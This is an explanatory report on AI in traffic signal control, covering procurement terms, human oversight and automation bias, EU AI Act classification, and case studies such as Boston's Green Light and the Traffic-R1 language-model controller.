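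The developers had planned to send timing requests through the state's existing central software, TACTICS, made by Siemens and later Yunex, but the vendor had no suitable interface and no plans to make one. They instead connected directly to the roadside controllers through NTCIP, an open standard for traffic equipment. This caused long delays because many controllers needed new internal software, but it left the state less dependent on one company.

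The new software also lacks safety features that are built into TACTICS. For now, it only chooses among timing plans that engineers have already checked in TACTICS. If it starts to create its own plans, the state will need another way to check them before using them. An agency that replaces part of an old system should therefore list the checks the old part performed, including those that nobody had to think about.

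DelDOT says the system is not a "set it and forget it" product, and that agencies can no longer buy a system once and then just maintain it. It recommends stable funding and a contract for specialized software development. USDOT's *Establish Stable Funding and Contracting Mechanisms to Maintain Specialized Software Development Services* (2025) repeats this advice for other agencies. Delaware also found its own software group important, but many cities have no comparable group.

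The state still expects to save labour, because technicians could leave daily timing changes to the software and concentrate on serious incidents. DelDOT also believes AI can monitor a road network better than any group of people, which is plausible given the millions of readings that arrive each day. But the department postponed its cost-benefit analysis, partly because the pandemic had disrupted normal traffic, so its report cannot show whether the savings exceed the cost of the developers.

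### Who has the skills now

No newer survey of adaptive-control users matches the one from 2010. The closest evidence comes from meetings organized by the National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), which supports US agencies that manage traffic. NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* reports on a June 2025 online meeting of 43 practitioners from 28 agencies. TSMO stands for transportation systems management and operations.

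In a poll, 15 of 20 participants said their organization offered no AI training, three said it did, and two expected it to soon. Nine said their operations or engineering staff would lead an AI project if it had to start immediately, while five named a consultant team, four named the IT department, and three didn't know. Only two of 29 respondents reported a finished AI strategy, although 14 had one in development.

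The people polled had chosen to attend a meeting about AI, so other agencies may have been even less prepared. The polls also covered every use of AI, including chatbots and document processing, and did not directly measure skill with traffic signals. An engineer with no AI training may still be very good at spotting a bad timing plan.

Participants worried that staff would lose knowledge as software took over routine work, and that nobody with the right expertise would check the results. Kyle Nelson, who is responsible for information security at Michigan's transport department, argued that having a person approve each result is not enough if that person only glances at it, and that the reviewer needs to know the subject. Nelson compared this to bridge design, which bridge engineers would not want IT staff to approve.

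Jim Anderson, of the company Beacon, argued that agencies need competent users more than people who can build models, just as most people who use a spreadsheet could not write the software. This is persuasive for daily work, because a signal engineer can judge a learned controller's timings without knowing how the training algorithm works. It is less persuasive for decisions such as whether to accept a retrained policy, which require someone who understands what the developer changed and how the test results could be misleading.

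AI may also reduce the shortage of experts. Iowa's transport department was considering an internal language-model tool to preserve the knowledge of staff who were about to retire. In a city with no specialist, a similar tool could read a controller's manual, explain a setting and draft a change. That would reduce reliance on the vendor's lone expert and shorten the months of learning reported in the 2010 survey. The tool could draw only on what staff had written down or entered into it, so the agency would have to start collecting their knowledge before they left. The polls did not measure whether such tools make up for missing staff.

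NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* describes a two-day meeting in Sacramento in May 2026, by which time agencies had moved on from asking whether to use AI to asking how to pay for it, contract for it, govern it and staff it. Some agencies are pooling money. TRB's *State DOT Council for Strategic AI Adoption* describes a $1.225 million programme of shared pilot projects and training materials for state transport departments.

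### What the contract should secure

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract. Afterwards, the vendor may be the only company able to change the system. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that federal agencies' difficulties in buying AI included contract terms, access to experts, data rights and continuous evaluation. Guidance for transport agencies is only now being developed. The federal office for intelligent transport systems (ITS JPO) scheduled a national webinar, *Demystifying AI Procurement* (2026), for September 2026, and also describes shared libraries of templates and procurement language.

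The experience of these agencies suggests several contract terms. Staff should be able to read, change and export every limit and weight without paying for each change, and the vendor should explain in writing what each one does. Some users in 2010 complained of a "black box" whose decisions they found difficult to explain. The contract should also fix a price for predictable later work, such as adding a junction, because expansion licences cost extra and 42 percent of users in the survey considered them too expensive.

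The agency should own the logs and keep them in a format that other software can read. They should record detector readings, faults, each decision, each changed setting and which kind of control was running. Keeping them for at least two years lets staff compare the same season across two years. An outside evaluator should also have access, so that the vendor is not the only one able to judge its product.

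Access to models is harder to negotiate, since a trained policy may be the vendor's most valuable secret. At a minimum, the agency needs to know what the policy observes, what its reward contains and what traffic it trained on. It also needs the right to test each version on traffic of its own choosing, which the vendor can allow without handing over the code. A third party can hold a copy of the model, along with the software and instructions needed to run it, and release them if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. These terms may raise the price, and a town buying one cheap, reversible controller could reasonably settle for fewer of them.

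The vendor should also notify the agency before every update, even one that only retrains the model, and should explain what changed and provide the test results. The agency can reasonably ask for a month for testing, as on Interstate 24. It should be able to refuse an update or return to the previous version. Urgent security repairs need a faster process, in which the vendor can explain the change afterward.

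Finally, the agency needs a way to return to conventional control without the vendor's servers or an active licence. Delaware's signal group can run under the new software, the old central software, a manual setting or a timetable. The timetable has to be kept current because fixed-time plans lose 3 percent of their effectiveness a year, according to the British leaflet on SCOOT. At that rate, a plan left unchanged for five years loses about 14 percent, and a city might then keep a failing adaptive system because the old plan would be worse.

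Cities should cover running costs in the same negotiation. At San Anselmo's prices, operating costs add up to the cost of installation after two and a half years. A city that budgets only for the purchase could lose support while the equipment is still almost new. Cities should also set aside staff time to update the conventional plans and practise switching back to them, which they can do on the days when they run those plans for monitoring.

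## What human oversight requires in law and in the control room

A contract can give an agency the right to refuse an update or return to conventional control, but that right is useful only if someone notices when to use it. People can oversee a traffic system by approving actions before the system takes them, supervising it live with the power to intervene, controlling its limits and software versions, or auditing its decisions afterwards.

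| Form of oversight | Information | Skill | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The proposed change and its likely effect on each group of road users | Signal timing and knowledge of the street | Minutes to days per decision | To refuse and keep the existing timings |
| Live supervision | The controller's current decisions, and a view of traffic that does not depend on its sensors | Recognizing abnormal traffic and running the road without the controller | Seconds to minutes | To override or switch off the controller at once |
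| Control of limits and versions | Settings, training conditions, test results and a history of changes | Signal engineering and enough statistics to judge a test | Days to weeks per release | To change a limit, reject a version or restore an old one |
| Audit afterwards | Full logs, complaints, crash records and independent measurements | Data analysis | Weeks per year | To see everything and require a correction |

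Approval works well when decisions are few. Suppose software drafts new timing plans for 200 junctions every three months. An engineer who spends half an hour on each needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. At three minutes each, the review takes ten hours, but the engineer can do little more than check that the splits add up.

Live supervision depends heavily on the operator's authority to intervene. An operator might see on camera that a controller has kept Cross Street at red for six minutes. If the operator has to telephone the vendor before changing anything, the agency is only observing the controller.

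Audits can find problems that nobody sees during a shift. An operator will probably notice a six-minute red light, but not that all year pedestrians at one crossing have waited ten seconds longer than the council's limit.

### 192,960 decisions a day

On Interstate 24, 67 signs each receive a new decision every 30 seconds:

$$67\times\frac{86{,}400}{30}=192{,}960\ \text{decisions a day}$$

If an operator took ten seconds to approve each sign decision, the work would take 536 hours a day, or 67 eight-hour shifts without breaks. One person would have less than half a second for each decision. A city with 200 learned signal controllers, each making a decision every ten seconds, would produce more than 1.7 million decisions a day.

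Most speed-limit decisions repeat the limit already on the sign, so operators could approve only the changes. If 2 percent of decisions were changes, operators would have about 3,900 to approve each day, which would take nearly 11 hours. But changes come in bursts. When a queue forms, a dozen signs may need lower limits within a minute or two, and that is when waiting for approval would do the most harm.

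Alerting an operator whenever a fixed rule corrects the controller would not help much either. The published shares for Interstate 24 imply about 30,000 such corrections a day. Most only lower a speed limit to the local maximum, but the rest would still trigger about 5,400 alerts a day, or nearly four a minute. Useful alerts have to be limited to rarer events, such as the rules correcting the same sign for ten minutes in a row, or a sign showing 70 mph where a camera shows stopped cars. Engineers have to define these events in advance, so good live supervision depends on earlier work on the rules.

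Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people run industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a person cannot check in real time that each of a computer's decisions is correct if the computer decides faster and weighs more information than the person can. The person can only judge at a higher level whether the results look acceptable.

If auditors check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. On Interstate 24, that could still mean 1,900 bad decisions a day. Software can compare every decision with the written rules, so auditors can study places where the controller obeyed all the rules but residents complained, crashes rose or a second sensor disagreed.

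### Which traffic systems count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for the systems it classes as "high-risk". Under Annex III, these include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Whether a signal controller or a forecasting model qualifies depends on the meaning of "safety component", which EU lawmakers clarified in July 2026.

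Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger them. According to the preamble, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) determines the purpose, and systems meant solely for performance optimization, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function.

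A controller trained only to reduce delay therefore seems not to meet the test of purpose, but it could still qualify because of what happens when it fails. The monitor in the roadside cabinet weakens that argument because it prevents conflicting green lights whatever the controller does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) instruct assessors to take such backup systems into account. However, the monitor cannot prevent gridlock that traps an ambulance, or red lights so long that pedestrians cross without waiting.

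In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the European Commission nevertheless lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as an example of a high-risk system. It includes a related system that also communicates with road users because of the risks of gridlock, delayed ambulances and junction crashes. The guidelines are not binding, and lawmakers changed the definition two months after the draft was published. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

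The change has not settled how the industry should read the law. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, reports that the new definition excludes systems used solely for optimization, but in the same article it gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of a high-risk system. Until the final guidelines or a court resolves this, a cautious agency would treat automatic signal control as high-risk.

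| System | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights | High-risk under the draft guidelines | The Commission gives it as an example, although the new definition leaves room for argument |
| AI that sets speed limits to warn of queues | Probably high-risk | Its purpose includes preventing crashes |
| Traffic analysis that triggers no changes | Not high-risk | The Commission gives it as an example |
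| A 15-minute forecast that operators read | Probably not high-risk | A person decides what to do with it |
| A forecast that switches signal plans automatically | Probably high-risk | An error directly changes the signals |
| Software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance | Probably not high-risk | It is one precaution among several |

The closest official comparison for traffic forecasts is software that forecasts imbalances in a power grid, for example at 15-minute intervals, under human supervision. An error could mislead companies and affect the stability of the grid. The European Commission still does not class the software as high-risk on its help page for the Act, because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the possible harm. The same reasoning seems to apply to an operator's traffic forecast. It is much weaker for a system like Delaware's, where forecasts can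 lead to new signal timings without an operator's decision.

A system that does not learn may also fall under the Act. The 2024 preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so ordinary actuated control is probably excluded. But the July regulation lists search and optimization among AI technologies, and SCOOT searches for better timings, so the status of older adaptive systems is uncertain.

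Using AI as the supervisor does not avoid the law either, because under the draft guidelines an AI system that supervises another system's safety function can itself be a safety component.

The entry may also exclude many towns, because the Commission interprets it as covering only road authorities and operators that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive on essential services. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in a capital city but not in a small town nearby. A critical authority does not have to reveal its status to vendors, but it can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchase contract.

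### Dates and later changes

The high-risk requirements for Annex III systems do not apply yet. Lawmakers moved the date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but there is no such standard yet for adequate human oversight.

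For a system already in use on December 2, 2027, the requirements generally apply only after a significant change to its design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Under these rules, it matters whether retraining counts as a significant change. The European Parliament and Council do not mention retraining when they explain the rule in the preamble. Under a related provision of the 2024 Act, a change to a system that continues to learn does not require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the change as part of the original assessment. By analogy, routine monthly retraining under a documented procedure would probably be acceptable, while a new reward that changes the controller's priorities would more likely count as a new design.

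### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As adopted in 2024, it lists what the people responsible must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
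- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organizations that use such systems. A road authority would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to retain the logs it controls for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for seasonal comparisons.

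Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's degree of autonomy and the circumstances of use. It does not require a person to approve every decision, so an agency could reasonably rely on fixed limits, checks on new versions and alerts for exceptions, as long as someone can also intervene.

Switching off the power to traffic signals is unsafe because drivers would meet a dark junction. A safe stop might switch the signals to an up-to-date timetable or, after a serious fault, to flashing red. Engineers have to prepare and test these arrangements before the operator's stop button is of any use.

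The law does not set a number of staff or a minimum time for reviewing a decision. The July amendment also relaxed the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems. Organizations must now help their staff develop their knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26's separate requirement of competent overseers is stronger, but it covers only high-risk systems.

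The Act also focuses more on physical safety than on dividing waiting time fairly. In the 2024 text, public bodies must assess how most Annex III systems affect fundamental rights before using them, but systems in critical infrastructure, including road traffic, are exempt. A controller that makes pedestrians wait much longer than drivers could therefore meet the oversight requirements.

### Ontario's law and the engineer's licence

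Ontario's law is broader in one respect because it governs public bodies' use of AI whether or not the system is a safety component. Kostyniuk (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Transportation Engineering*, a paper for Canadian transport engineers, describes the province's Bill 194 as requiring disclosure, human oversight and risk frameworks for AI in public services. The Act leaves important details to regulations, including which public bodies and uses the duties cover, so a traffic department cannot tell from the Act alone what it must do. Kostyniuk expects the requirements to reach private consultants too, through their contracts with public clients.

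Professional licensing adds a personal duty. Kostyniuk advises engineers to treat AI like a junior member of staff and review its work, because final responsibility stays with the licensed engineer. This comparison suits a program that drafts a timing plan, because the engineer can read the plan, visit the junction and correct mistakes before anyone uses it.

It is less suitable for a controller that makes thousands of decisions an hour, because no engineer could review a junior colleague's work at that speed. An engineer can, however, take responsibility for the controller's limits, the evidence from its tests and the decision to put a version into use. A licence gives the engineer a professional reason to refuse a manager who wants to skip a test, but the engineer still needs the vendor's test results and enough time to read them.

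Responsibility without control can also be unfair. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, calls the person held responsible a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. For example, if a faulty update causes many false alarms and an operator misses a real one among them, disciplining the operator will not fix the update.

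### How well people supervise automation

Legal duties rest on the assumption that a suitable person with the right tools will notice a fault. Bainbridge gave several reasons to doubt this. Designers often automate the easy parts of a job and leave people to do the parts they could not automate and to watch for failures. Even motivated people find it hard to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens. If something goes wrong, they have to take over in unusual conditions, using skills they have rarely practised.

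Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. For example, a turning lane might lose capacity because drivers have started parking near the stop line. An adaptive controller would lengthen the turning phase, so the queue would still clear for several weeks. Operators would notice a problem only when the phase reached its maximum during a busy evening, although earlier data would have shown the extra green time.

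Experiments support the concern about attention. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers carried out simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. They were also much better at catching failures when monitoring was their only task. Control-room operators also have other tasks, and may be answering the telephone and following a crash on camera when a controller fails.

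Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found a similar effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated cockpit worked with or without an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the ordinary instruments. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

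These percentages do not transfer directly to traffic operators, because the participants were not professionals at the task and the experimenters arranged far more failures than a good controller would have. But greater experience may not solve the problem. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that experts were also prone to complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice or instructions did not remove either.

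The experiments also focus on the moments when automation fails, so they do not show that people would do better without it. A busy operator watching dozens of cameras unaided would miss many crashes. On Interstate 24, unexpectedly low speed limits already help operators find some crashes.

People may also lose skills they no longer use. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. Similarly, a signal engineer might still remember how to enter a longer green but be slower to work out why a queue formed, although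 engineers usually have more time to think than pilots do.

Direct evidence about traffic operators is scarce. Practitioners in Kostyniuk's survey listed loss of skill among their concerns about AI, but the survey had only 11 respondents and collected opinions without testing anyone.

*Why traffic management will always need humans*, an opinion article from the trade-fair organizer Intertraffic, argues that experienced operators are needed for unusual events. Its examples include a burst water main that floods a junction during the school run and an overturned trailer full of pigs. In such events, an experienced operator may know which residential streets could not handle the diverted traffic and which organizations to call. This is plausible, but the article does not measure how often operators make better decisions than software.

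According to the same article, software will take over routine work while people handle the unexpected. Bainbridge's argument reveals a problem with this division of labour, because operators acquire much of their judgement by handling ordinary queues and small incidents. If software handles those, new operators will need another way to gain the experience that the article presents as valuable.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

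In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from various governments and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can also make matters worse by making faulty systems seem acceptable. A human overseer reassures the public, and the agency and vendor can shift responsibility to that person.

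Suppose a city wants to buy a learned controller whose cameras often miss pedestrians at night. The vendor admits the problem but says an operator will supervise the junction. The city accepts this and installs the controller at 200 junctions, with one operator on duty overnight. The operator will almost never notice a missed pedestrian, but without the promise of supervision the city might have insisted on push buttons or better cameras.

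Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using it is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

His argument is strongest where a fault is hard to see and the person affected has little chance to correct it. Many of the systems he discusses help officials make decisions about individuals, for example in criminal courts. A traffic agency, by contrast, can measure delay across thousands of journeys, restore the old timings in minutes and block the most dangerous actions with fixed rules, so it does not have to rely on an operator's attention for everything.

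If the existing timings are ten years old, drivers and pedestrians keep losing time while the agency delays a new controller to gather evidence about oversight. A full public review for every junction would be excessive, but it makes more sense for the choice of weights, a citywide purchase or a system that could endanger people if its supervisor missed a fault.

None of this answers Green's main point about evidence. If an agency's safety case depends on a person catching a particular fault, the agency needs to know how often people catch it.

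### Training, practice and better alarms

Some ways of improving supervision work better than others. Telling staff about automation bias takes little effort and helps to meet the awareness requirement in Article 14, but the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey suggests that it will not be enough.

Experiencing failures appears more useful. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although not completely. The study was small, but a traffic agency could easily copy the method by giving its operators a few mornings of training with a stuck detector, a misaligned camera or an incorrect roadworks schedule.

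Practice at manual control addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take control for a short period in each shift or, if that was unrealistic, giving them time in a simulator. An operator can practise on a recording of a difficult evening without delaying real drivers. The pilots' results suggest that the exercise should include diagnosis as well as entering commands. The operator might see the traffic data without the controller's suggestions and have to explain the queue before choosing a plan.

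Better alarms reduce the need for constant watching, but their value depends on how rare faults are. Suppose software checks each of the 67 signs on Interstate 24 once an hour. In a 30-day month it would make

$$67\times 24\times 30=48{,}240\ \text{checks}$$

If one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, operators would receive about 48 false alarms a month. If one real fault occurred that month, only about one alarm in 49 would be real, even if the software caught the fault. Operators would soon learn to expect alarms to be false. If the false-alarm rate fell to one in 10,000, there would be about five false alarms a month, and roughly one alarm in six would be real.

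An alarm should also help the operator decide what to do, which Delaware's email alerts did not do. A more useful message would identify the suspect detector, show a nearby camera image and include an option to switch the junction to its timetable. If the correct response is always the same, the software can make the switch itself and inform the operator afterwards.

### Testing the overseers

A traffic agency can measure its own oversight by staging faults. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures. The agency could add faults to recorded data or to a copy of the live system, so that drivers would not be affected. It would log whether the operator noticed each fault, how long that took and whether the response was correct.

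A modest number of tests gives useful information. If operators catch all of 10 staged faults, the agency can be 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 74 percent of similar ones. If they catch all of 20, the figure rises to 86 percent. The faults have to resemble real ones. Staff should not know when to expect them, because the test would then measure how well operators perform when they are unusually alert.

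The agency should run the same faults through its monitoring software. If operators catch 12 of 20 stuck detectors and a simple program catches all 20, the program should do that job. People might do better on faults that the program's designers did not foresee, and the agency can test this by asking an outside engineer to invent some of the faults.

The agency also needs to test the engineers who review software versions. An engineer who has approved 16 versions in a row may have seen only good ones, or may have stopped reading the test results closely. The agency could occasionally submit a version with a known defect, such as a reward that omits side-street delay, with a separate lock to prevent its installation on the road. If the engineer approves that version, the agency will know that the review needs more time, better information or a different reviewer.

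## How oversight changes as systems become more autonomous

A traffic-control system is more autonomous when it can change more without a person's approval. A city can let it change nothing, adjust timings within limits, respond to incidents, or revise its own model and settings. The city may let software do more without approval if, for example, tests show that a program finds stuck detectors more reliably than the city's operators do.

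| What the system may change alone | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Google's Green Light, which suggests new signal timings to cities | Engineers check each suggestion, enter it in the controller and decide whether to keep it |
| Timings within limits | SCOOT and SCATS | Engineers set the limits, compare the software's picture of traffic with the street and deal with faults |
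| Its response to incidents | The speed limits on Interstate 24, which drop soon after traffic slows | Operators look for the cause, and developers test each new version |
| Its own model | Delaware's traffic forecasts, whose models retrain automatically | Engineers check in advance every timing plan that the forecasts can select |

An agency can grant these permissions separately. Delaware's system has a lot of freedom in how it learns but very little in what it does on the road.

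### Green Light in Boston

Google Research's *Green Light* describes software that suggests changes to a city's traffic signals without needing a connection to them. The software uses driving data from Google Maps to infer how a junction's signals currently work, including their cycle length, splits and coordination with neighbouring junctions. It then models how cars stop and wait at the junction and suggests a change. The city's engineers accept or reject the suggestion, and they can enter an accepted change in the city's own system in as little as five minutes. Google reports the effect on traffic two weeks later.

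Boston began using the tool in 2024. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, describes the results in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Engineers made the suggested changes at more than a quarter of the city's 900 signals. Most changes were small, such as moving a few seconds from one phase to another. Delay at the changed junctions fell by 13 percent on average, but the city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they did not help or made something worse.

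The City of Boston said its engineers assessed each suggestion for safety, feasibility and effectiveness. According to Franklin-Hodge, the software sometimes misjudges the order of the phases at complicated junctions, because it infers the order from the movement of cars. It also does not account for pedestrians. At a busy junction near a train station, a longer cycle might help drivers but make the many people on foot wait longer. Some suggestions were caused by a broken detector or a wrongly configured plan, and the right response was to fix the fault.

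Engineers had approved all the changes that the city later reversed, so their review had missed problems that measurements later revealed. Franklin-Hodge does not say how many suggestions the engineers initially rejected, so it is unclear how much harm the review prevented. Engineers' own changes can also go wrong. Google's researchers studied changes to signal plans at more than 9,900 junctions in ten cities and found that many changes in cycle time increased delay.

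There is reason for some caution about the 13 percent figure. Google measured the effect of its own suggestions, and it chooses junctions where it expects a large improvement. Franklin-Hodge does not say whether the average includes the changes that Boston reversed.

Fixed rules could replace part of the engineers' review. Boston requires at least 20 seconds for a 45-foot crossing, which matches 7 seconds of "walk" plus 45 feet at 3.5 feet per second. Software can check that minimum and could also apply a maximum cycle length near stations. If the city gave the tool its actual phase sequences, the tool would not have to guess them. But Franklin-Hodge says the tool was running in weeks rather than months or years because it was not integrated, and connecting it more closely would lose some of that simplicity.

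### From typing in plans to updating them daily

*Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates a more tedious task, entering the signal plan. An engineer describes the plan in ordinary English or Chinese. A language model turns the description into a list of phases, and conventional code calculates when each one starts and ends. The code also warns the engineer about conflicting movements and pedestrian times that are too short.

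In tests on 306 descriptions, more than 94 percent of the resulting plans were correct, which means up to 18 could have been wrong. The automatic warnings would not catch a plan that is safe but gives five extra seconds to the wrong street, so the engineer still has to check that the plan matches what they meant.

Engineers can't practically approve every plan if plans change much more often. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) addresses the many cities that still use fixed timings and seldom revise them. Under day-to-day retiming, each junction's morning plan stays the same all morning, and software updates it between days using ordinary traffic totals. A city with 200 junctions could have 200 new morning plans every day, too many for an engineer to review properly.

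If a system updates its own signal plans, engineers would have to approve the updating method and its limits. They would also need to check that repeated updates lead to a stable plan. If a longer green attracts drivers from another route, the next day's data will seem to justify an even longer one, although the plan itself caused some of the extra traffic.

### How experts taught Traffic-R1

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Traffic-R1* a system that combines approval of routine plans with faster action during incidents. Traffic-R1 is a small language model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it runs on a single graphics processor.

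The model's training began with 3,000 traffic scenarios. For each one, another model suggested which movements should get a green light, a simulator tested the suggestion, and two of the eleven participating traffic-control experts reviewed it. If they rejected it, they supplied the correct choice. The researchers kept the final choices but left out the reasoning, so that the model would develop its own.

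During training, the model gave several answers to each scenario. An answer earned a reward for matching the experts' choice exactly and for following the required format. The training method then compared it with the other answers:

$$A^{(j)}=r^{(j)}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}r^{(l)}$$

Here $r^{(j)}$ is the reward for answer $j$, $k$ is the number of answers, and $A^{(j)}$ is how far that reward is above or below the average. If one answer in four matches the experts and the reward depends only on matching, $A^{(j)}$ is 0.75 for that answer and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes the matching answer more likely and the others less likely. When all four match, $A^{(j)}$ is zero for every answer, so the experts' choices have the most effect on scenarios where the model is still inconsistent.

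The model then trained without expert answers on 16 simulated junctions with up to 8,000 vehicles an hour. The reward depended on queues and waiting times over a whole run and was split equally among the decisions made. A poor decision in a successful run therefore got as much credit as a good one, although comparing many runs reduces this problem.

Zou and colleagues tested the finished model, Traffic-R1, on five sets of simulated traffic from Jinan and Hangzhou. Average travel times were 1.5 to 7.3 percent shorter than under MaxPressure, a simple rule based on queue lengths. The researchers also say that Traffic-R1 outperformed reinforcement-learning controllers trained specifically for each test, but their table shows that one of those controllers had shorter travel times in three of the five cases. Traffic-R1 still came close without any new training, which could save a city a lot of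 work.

Handling incidents was harder for Traffic-R1. The researchers collected 200 written examples of incidents from traffic authorities and treated the traffic managers' recorded responses as correct. For incidents at a single junction, Traffic-R1 agreed with the managers 85 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a general model more than 200 times as large. Newer models may do better than both.

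Some of these examples show how much a decision can depend on context. The managers gave the green light to east-west traffic after an accident in an eastbound lane, but to north-south traffic after vehicles spun out in a westbound lane. The first report mentions heavy congestion, which may explain the difference, but the managers could also have known something that was not in the reports.

### Traffic-R1 on the street

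Traffic-R1 helps run ten busy junctions in a large, unnamed Chinese city, used by more than 55,000 drivers each day. Safety rules prevented Zou and colleagues from giving the model full control. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's traffic from 30 days of data, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority approve the plan before use. During an incident, the model can adjust the signals immediately under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues do not say whether an expert has to confirm each adjustment first.

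For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and operators who controlled the signals by hand. The researchers recorded results on weekdays from 4 to 7:30 p.m.

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Working hours per day | "2+" | "0.5+" | about −75% |

The paper's summary is more cautious, reporting that queues fell by more than 5 percent and that the operators' workload halved. That workload figure would fit the table if "0.5+" means anything from half an hour to an hour.

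This was an on-off comparison, as in Mesa, but each condition had at most 15 weekday evenings. A test with so few days can reliably detect only a change about as large as the normal day-to-day variation, and the researchers do not report that variation. Because the comparison was with manual control, it also does not show whether ordinary adaptive control would have shortened the queues just as much.

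The workload figure combines planning the phases and responding to incidents. It excludes the time the 11 experts spent on the training data and any work on cameras, radar and new versions of the model. The result is good evidence that operators spent less time on daily control, but it does not show that the whole system needed less human work.

It is also unclear how carefully the experts reviewed the plans. Half an hour for ten junctions allows at most three minutes each, and less if the experts also have to supervise incidents. Such quick reviews leave room for automation bias, which the authority could test for by putting deliberate mistakes in some plans.

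### Language models behind fixed rules

A fixed rule can check a language model's choices faster than a person can. Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, proposes a controller that works in four steps:

1. A forecasting model uses the past two minutes of traffic to predict queues over the next minute.
2. A simple controller proposes to extend the current green or change it.
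3. The language model receives a summary, accepts or adjusts the proposal, and explains its choice.
4. A safety filter checks the minimum and maximum green, the yellow time, and any pedestrian or emergency request.

If the language model's choice breaks a rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted choice or reverts to the simple controller's proposal. It also discards answers in the wrong format. The system can save time by calling the language model only when queues grow quickly or the two best options are nearly equal. Shi describes the published results as illustrative and says real simulation results should replace them, so there is no evidence yet that the design improves traffic.

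As on Interstate 24, a choice can pass every check and still be poor. For example, the language model could give Main Street the maximum green time in every cycle while drivers on Cross Street waited.

*Autonomous Traffic Signal Optimization Using Digital Twin and Agentic AI* (2026) restricts the language model further. Other programs test possible timings in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the road network that receives live data. The language model only explains the chosen timing to the operator, because its answers can vary unpredictably. This makes the model's mistakes less likely to affect the signals, but an operator could still trust a bad timing because the explanation is fluent.

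### AI agents and the calibration of simulators

AI can reduce the total need for experts only if it also takes over work done away from the control room. Calibration is one of the slowest parts of that work. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 estimate that collecting the data and then building and calibrating a freeway simulation typically takes 180 to 4,500 working hours.

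Researchers have published many automatic methods, but Hickert and colleagues argue that these rely on manual work that nobody records. People still decide which settings the program may adjust, by how much, and from what starting values.

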